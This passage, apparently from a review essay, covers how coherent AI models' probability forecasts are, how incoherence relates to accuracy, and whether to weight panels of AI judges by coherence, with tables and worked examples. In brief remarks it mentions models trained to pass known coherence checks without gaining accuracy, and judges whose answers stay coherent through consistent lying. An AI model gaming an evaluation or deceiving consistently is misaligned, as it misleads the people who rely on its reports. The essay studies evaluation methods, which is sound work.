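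A model's measured incoherence also depends on how its probabilities are obtained. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, whether a given label applied to a text and whether it did not. The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 100% by 6 points on average. For Qwen, the average difference was 12 points when it wrote out its probabilities, and 29 points when the researchers took them from how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" as its first word. With the second method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A comparison between models is therefore fair only if the evaluator obtains their probabilities in the same way.

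Some of the errors resembled people's. Each text had three possible labels, and when Jev was asked for the probability of each one separately, its answers totalled 114%. Qwen showed no such excess. Calling the alternative "either of the other two labels" instead of "not this label" did not raise either system's answers, although support theory predicts that it would in people.

### Which answers to doubt

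Potash's problems required a model to work out something that the text left unstated. In one, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and a source's past record gives a hint about which kind it is. The model gives its probability that the plant will close. In separate sessions, it also gives the probability that one of the sources is careful, the probability of closure if that source is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careless. The correct values are 30.7%, 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, and they fit together because

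.258 × .114 + .742 × .374 = .307.

This equation is the law of total probability. The left side, computed from the model's own three answers, is the model's decomposition. Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the decomposition. If a model got the three parts right but answered 40% directly, the gap would be .41. Near 50%, a gap of .1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

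A gap can appear because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, or because its judgments really conflict. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Gaps of +.5, −.4 and −.1 on one problem average zero, so they are noise, which averaging several answers would remove. Gaps of +.5, +.4 and +.3 point to a contradiction that remains however often someone asks. The calculation squares each problem's average gap, subtracts the part noise would leave in an average of three, and takes the square root of the mean over all problems. The table gives the results in log-odds.

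| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Lasting contradiction | Average error of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .08 | .16 | .08 | .34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .12 | .34 | .00 | .38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | .15 | .30 | .27 | .37 |
| Grok 4.7 | .21 | .51 | .21 | .47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .26 | .50 | .28 | .73 |
| GLM 5.3 | .26 | .53 | .11 | .41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | .37 | .64 | .35 | .50 |

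GLM and Gemini have the same average gap and about the same noise, but averaging removes most of GLM's contradictions, while Gemini's persist. The estimates of lasting contradiction are rough because they come from only 83 comparisons per model. Potash could be confident that lasting contradiction was above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The direction of the contradictions also varied from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove them.

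Simpler checks would have missed nearly all of this. Every model's probabilities for the unstated possibilities (careful or careless, for example) typically summed to within 2 points of 100%. The gaps were also close to zero when the text stated every number and the problem required only calculation. They were largest when the statement being judged was true only if several others were, and the text described the sources' reliability in words.

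Within each model, problems with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations of .40 to .62. When the gap exceeded .5, the direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as when the gap was below .1. Someone who does not know the correct answer can therefore use a large gap as a warning that the direct answer may be inaccurate.

Potash points out that part of this link is mechanical, because two conflicting answers cannot both be close to the truth. If the two answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size on every problem, the gap between them would correlate with the direct answer's error at about .46, even though no problem was harder than another. In practice the two answers share some of their error, which weakens the mechanical link, so the observed correlations probably also reflect hard problems that make both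 answers less accurate.

The shared error also makes a small gap weak evidence of accuracy. Where the gap was below .1, the direct answers were still off by an average of .21 to .41 in log-odds, or about 5 to 10 points near 50%. Chen and Li measured exactly how much error the gap doesn't show. If two answers to one question are p and p′, their average error is half the difference between them plus the distance from the correct value to the nearer answer. That distance counts as zero if the correct value lies between them. In one case the correct probability was 69.4%, and Jev's answers were 84% to the yes/no question and 97% to the two-option question. Half the difference accounts for 6.5 of the 21.1 points of average error. Across the four systems, the disagreement accounted for 11% to 52% of the average error.

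A model's stated confidence is an alternative warning sign that doesn't require a second question. Chen and Li tested acting only on the half of the cases in which a system's two answers agreed most closely. This led to better decisions than acting on a random half for two of the four systems, but it beat acting on the half with the most confident answers only for Jev.

Longer reasoning did not make Potash's models more coherent. GPT and Opus used 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek nearly 17,000. When Potash compared wordings of the same question, the wording that drew more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent. Being able to reason at all may matter more. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, report that models generally break Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs on new evidence, but do far better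 when they can reason and run code.

### Whether a repair makes an answer more accurate

One of Potash's problems shows how a repair can help. A table listed 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had charged some of the batteries slowly. DeepSeek put the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly at 67.35%. That is the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity, but most of those charged slowly came from the better line. The correct answer weights each line by its share of all the batteries, which gives 60.5%. When asked for each part of this calculation separately, DeepSeek got them all right, so combining its answers gives exactly 60.5%.

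On average, however, the decomposition was no better than the direct answer. It was closer to the truth on only 39% to 49% of problems, depending on the model, and reduced the average error for only three of the seven models, by at most .07. When the two answers were more than .5 apart, the decomposition was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. A user could therefore tell from a large gap that something was wrong, but not which answer to trust.

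Replacing the direct answer with the decomposition is more drastic than applying the coherent approximation principle, which would change all the answers a little. But the accuracy guarantee would not cover those smaller changes either, because the law of total probability multiplies probabilities together.

The guarantee does cover two answers to the same question, where coherentizing means replacing both with their average. The squared error of that average is always lower than the mean of the two answers' squared errors, but using the average can still lead to a worse decision. Chen and Li supposed that the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and .10 for declining to answer, so a system should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. The table applies this rule to the case where the correct probability is 69.4%.

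| | Probability | Squared error | Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 84% | .021 | declines | .10 |
| Two-option question | 97% | .076 | answers yes | .31 |
| Average of the two | 90.5% | .045 | answers yes | .31 |

The average has a lower squared error than the other two have on average (.049), but it just passes the threshold and leads to the costly action. Across all 1,000 populations, averaging lowered Jev's cost by .035 compared with picking one of the two question types at random, and raised it by .002 compared with always asking the yes/no question. An organizer who knows which question type works better gains little from averaging in the other.

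### Panels of models

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, applied the coherent approximation principle to a panel of four AI models. Each question in a linked set went to a randomly drawn model, which imitates systems that hand parts of a job to different models. In one example, four models each judged the probability that the largest stock market debut by an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors formed a partition, but no model knew about the others, and the answers totalled 250% instead of 100%, which gives an ι of .75.

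Kotawala first coherentized each model's own answers, so any remaining incoherence came from combining different models. The combined answers were incoherent for 94% of the partitions and 66% of the pairs of opposites. Coherentizing them again lowered the Brier score on questions with known outcomes by .014 for opposites, .008 for "and" statements and .005 for partitions. The score rose by .003 for "or" statements, which may be chance. It could not have risen if all the recorded outcomes had obeyed the rules of logic, and Kotawala attributes the rise to a few that did not. A separate calculation on 1,770 sets gives an average fall of .018, larger than the fall for any of the four types, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

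With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average ι for partitions fell from .118 to .072, but 98% of the combined answers were still incoherent. Asking another language model to reconcile the numbers left 15% of partitions with an ι above .05. The exact calculation left none above .05 and took about a millisecond.

These gains are measured against the panel's unrepaired answers, which were incoherent because each question went to only one model. If all four models had answered every question, the equal-weight average of their coherentized answers would have been coherent without further repair, but this would have required four times as many answers. Kotawala's results therefore support coherentizing when different models answer different questions, but they do not test whether it beats a plain average.

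Some researchers have looked for coherent probabilities inside a model instead of in its answers. Hess and Levine proposed training small programs, called probes, to read a probability from a model's internal state, and choosing the probes whose readings come closest to obeying the rules of probability. They added a reward for decisiveness to rule out probes that always read 50%. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that such rules can be used to recover coherent probabilities from a model's internal representations, and that the recovered values were better for models whose ordinary answers were more coherent.

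None of these studies gives more coherent models more weight when combining a panel's forecasts, and no published test of such weighting has turned up so far. Andrews and Sarkar's experiment is suited to one, since all 15 models answered the same 14 questions about each stock and have both a coherence score and a Brier score. Averaging their answers with weights based on coherence, with the tuning parameter chosen on some dates and tested on others, would show whether the .91 correlation between the rankings can be used to improve a panel's forecasts.

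## What carries over from ranking people to ranking AI judges

Coherence weighting helped panels of people most when six conditions held:

- The judges differed in how much they knew.
- Judges who knew the answer found it easier to be coherent.
- Few judges were coherent out of habit.
- The judges could not easily notice the links between questions.
- The judges made different mistakes.
- Nobody rewarded the judges for being coherent.

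AI models differ in knowledge, and the more accurate ones tend to be more coherent. The other conditions are less certain to hold, mainly because models share errors and because developers can train a model to be coherent.

### Knowledge and coherence

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about 8% of the questions, the best model was wrong and another was right. Weighting models by coherence could help on those questions if coherence indicated which model to believe.

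How well coherence predicts accuracy depends on which rule the evaluator checks. Paleka and colleagues found correlations above .9 between forecasting accuracy and some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, while other checks gave little signal. The conditional check requires the chance of P times the chance of Q given P to equal the chance of both, so a judge who answers 50% to everything fails it.

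Easier checks may not separate models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested had excellent scores on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply one another. If nearly every judge has a perfect score, the weights are nearly equal and the weighted average is close to the unweighted one.

### Coherence by habit

Very few people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything. Unlike a person's habit, a model's habit affects every copy of it, so a panel of ten copies could contain ten judges who are coherent only because they all answer 50% to everything.

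Other habits besides always answering 50% can make a judge coherent without making it accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A model that answered every question about a company from the same table of past frequencies would also be coherent, even if it ignored the news that the company was about to go bankrupt.

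*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a partial remedy for panels of AI judges that compare items in pairs and give the probability that one is better. The method estimates each judge's reliability, favouring judges that are internally consistent and distinguish clearly between items. A judge that answers 50% to every comparison should gain no influence, because it doesn't distinguish between items. But a judge that consistently prefers the longer answer would still look reliable.

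### Noticing the links

Asking a model linked questions in separate sessions removes its memory of earlier answers, as spacing the questions did for students. But this makes little difference if the model makes the same guess every time, and GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers.

Suppose a model does not know who won an election and always gives one candidate a 50% chance and another 30%. If asked in a new session whether either of them won, the model can work out the two guesses again, add them, and answer 80%. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to reason through related events in this way. Researchers still find contradictions between sessions, which shows that current models do not do this reliably, so separate sessions remain useful.

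### Shared errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of each pair of models correlated at .77 on average, compared with the .1 to .3 that Spiro cites as typical between people.

If n judges are equally accurate and their errors correlate at r, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

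n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three models correlated at r = .77 count as 1.2 independent judges, and adding more models could never raise that above 1.3. Three people correlated at r = .2 count as 2.1, and a very large crowd approaches 5.

The .77 probably overstates how far the models share mistaken beliefs, because Spiro measured errors against outcomes, and the luck in an outcome affects every forecaster alike. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, and each independently misses the correct 50% by about 20 points in a random direction. Their errors against the outcomes still correlate at .86, because heads makes both forecasts look too low and tails makes both look too high. The human figures are comparable only if they come from similar yes/no outcomes.

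Other evidence does not have this problem. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. On questions of Colombian law, which have settled answers, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, fewer than the best single model.

Choosing models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so a panel of the best models may be one of the least diverse.

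Coherence weighting cannot correct an error that every judge shares. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest answers, so if every model puts an event with a 40% chance at between 70% and 75%, no weights will bring the average near 40%. The error may not lower the coherence scores either, since a model that misunderstands a law can apply the same misunderstanding to every linked question.

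### Training for coherence

Nobody had trained the students or the turtle workers to get good coherence scores. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to do so. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search first answered each question separately. A smaller model then read the forecasts and reasoning for a set of linked questions and revised the forecasts. Its training reward gave about equal weight to accuracy, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts.

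They tested the revised forecasts and several alternatives on 1,587 new questions. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of the sum-to-100% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model revises the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
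| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every coherence violation either improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it. The trained model did best, but its accuracy gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when it was not given the forecaster's reasoning. It also had to be trained on questions with known outcomes.

These results show how far training could distort coherence weights. The original probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points away from 100%, and the trained model's to about 7 points away. With β = 10, this would raise the forecaster's weight from about .22 to .60, while its Brier score improved by 9%. The untrained model's forecasts would get a weight of 1, more than four times the original weight, although they were less accurate.

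If a developer trains a model to pass coherence checks, an evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping some checks private. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove violations of chosen rules. The adjustments made it more consistent on those rules but not on others, and did not make its forecasts more accurate. Checks that a developer has not trained for should therefore remain more informative, at least until models learn coherence in general.

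### One panel worked by hand

Three models each give the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite. The event then occurs. The table shows their answers, the coherentized chance of the event, and the exponential weights with β = 10.

| | Event, opposite | Event, coherentized | ι | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90%, 30% | 80% | .141 | .243 |
| Model B | 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
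| Model C | 2%, 98% | 2% | 0 | 1 |

The equal-weight average of the coherentized answers is (80 + 50 + 2) / 3 = 44%. The coherence-weighted average is

(.243 × 80 + 50 + 2) / 2.243 = 32%.

Weighting the models by coherence raises the squared error from .31 to .46. Model A is the only one that rated the event likely, but it is also the only one to lose weight, because its probabilities are incoherent. Models B and C lose no weight because their probabilities are coherent, even though B's may be uninformed and C's are confidently wrong.

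| Panel | Equal weights | Coherence weights |
|---|---|---|
| All three models | 44% | 32% |
| Without Model C | 65% | 56% |
| Without Model B | 41% | 17% |
| All three and a copy of Model C | 33.5% | 23% |

Removing Model C makes both the weighted and unweighted averages more accurate, but the weighted average is still the less accurate of the two because Model B has four times Model A's weight. An additivity check might expose Model B, but no coherence check would expose Model C if all its answers were consistent with its mistaken belief. Adding a copy of Model C makes both averages worse, and a supervisor who saw two coherent models agree might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

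One event is not enough to show that weighting is usually harmful. If the event had not occurred, 32% would have scored better than 44%. The lower number is the better forecast whenever the true chance is below 38%, the midpoint of the two. The supervisor cannot tell from the models' probabilities whether coherent models are right often enough in cases like this one for weighting to help.

### Reasons to use coherence anyway

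A coherence check works on questions whose answers are not yet known. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. A bettor's sure profit from its forecasts was between .007 and .008, more than three times the profit from its next-day forecasts. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028 or earlier, which evaluators could use years before the outcomes were known.

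The check also helps identify answers that need another look, since each of Potash's seven models made larger errors where its answers conflicted more. Coherentizing cannot raise a judge's total squared error when the rules involve only adding and subtracting probabilities.

That guarantee does not cover the single answer a supervisor cares about. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Coherentizing changes both to 45%, which makes the first answer worse if 40% was exactly right.

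Mild weighting limits the damage when more coherent judges are not more accurate. In the panel of Models A, B and C, β = 1 gives 42%, only 2 points below the equal-weight average. Mild weighting also brings smaller gains when coherence does indicate accuracy.

The main objection to relying on coherence alone is that a judge can pass every check without being accurate. Habit, training, consistent misunderstanding and consistent lying can all produce coherent answers. Ruling these out requires some outside information about accuracy.

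### Questions with known answers

The most direct source of that information is a set of questions whose answers the supervisor already knows. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a simple way to turn the results into weights when judges give yes/no verdicts. The supervisor counts each judge's right and wrong answers, adds one to both counts, and divides the first by the second. A "yes" from that judge multiplies the odds by this ratio, and a "no" divides them by it.

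Suppose Model A got eight of ten such questions right, Model B five and Model C four. Model A answers yes on the new event, and Model C answers no.

- Model A's ratio is 9 to 3, so its "yes" multiplies the odds by 3.
- Model B's ratio is 6 to 6, so its verdict changes nothing.
- Model C's ratio is 5 to 7, so its "no" divides the odds by 5/7, which multiplies them by 1.4.

Starting from even odds, we get 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 81%. Model C has been wrong more often than right, so its "no" counts slightly in favour of the event.

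Under this method, a model with no scored answers has a ratio of 1 to 1 and no influence, whereas coherence weighting gives such a model full weight if its judgments are coherent.

However, ten questions are too few to make these weights reliable. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and their errors are independent, the worse one will score higher on 20 questions about 18% of the time. Coherence separated models much more clearly than accuracy did in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, but it is only an indirect measure of what the supervisor cares about.

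Test questions with known answers can also show whether judges tend to make the same errors. *JudgeMoE* (2026) includes a comparison method that gives less weight to AI judges whose errors on such questions are large or highly correlated with those of other judges. Suppose three models are equally accurate, but the errors of two correlate at .77 while the third's are independent. The most accurate weighted average gives the independent model 47% of the weight and each of the others 26.5%. Coherence weighting gives each model a third if all three are equally coherent.

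The main difficulty with AI judges is finding questions whose answers were not in their training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the Metaculus questions as probable leaks because all three models were nearly certain and right. Without those questions, the models' Brier scores worsened from .16–.18 to .21–.25. Some of the flagged questions may have been easy, but a supervisor who reuses old questions could overestimate every model on the panel.

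Collins and colleagues described their best gains from coherence weighting as comparable to those from methods that score people's past performance. Nobody has shown the same for AI panels. Until someone does, even a small set of new questions with known answers is a better basis than coherence alone for giving AI judges very different weights.

### What a supervisor may infer

A model's incoherence sets a minimum for its total error, which for Model A is 20 points. High incoherence is a reason to ask again in different wordings and to look for evidence from outside the model, but it does not show which answer is wrong or that another model would do better.

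We can conclude much less from low incoherence. Suppose half of the available models are well informed about a topic, and 90% of those pass a coherence check. The table shows how the result should change a supervisor's view of a model, depending on how often poorly informed models pass.

| Poorly informed models that pass | Chance that a model is well informed if it passes | Chance that it is well informed if it fails |
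|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |

If training raises the pass rate of poorly informed models from 30% to 80%, passing the check is almost no evidence that a model is well informed. Before giving credit for low incoherence, a supervisor should therefore find out whether the developer trained the model for consistency, whether the model received the linked questions together, and whether an uninformative answer could pass.

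A difference in coherence between two models may also be due to chance. Potash could reliably distinguish only nine of the 21 pairs of models by their average gaps. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash were not one of those nine pairs, although Gemini's average error was about twice as large. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they have not shown their ranking of 15 models would stay the same if the models were asked differently.

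If the difference in coherence is large, holds across several demanding checks, and appears when both models answer the same questions in the same format, the more coherent model is more likely to be more accurate. That justifies giving it somewhat more weight, provided neither developer trained for consistency. If the choice between the models matters, the supervisor can look up the answers to questions on which they disagree, since questions on which they agree can't show which is better. If the models are right 80% and 70% of the time, checking 20 disagreements instead of 20 random questions cuts the chance of ranking the worse one higher from about 18% to 7%.
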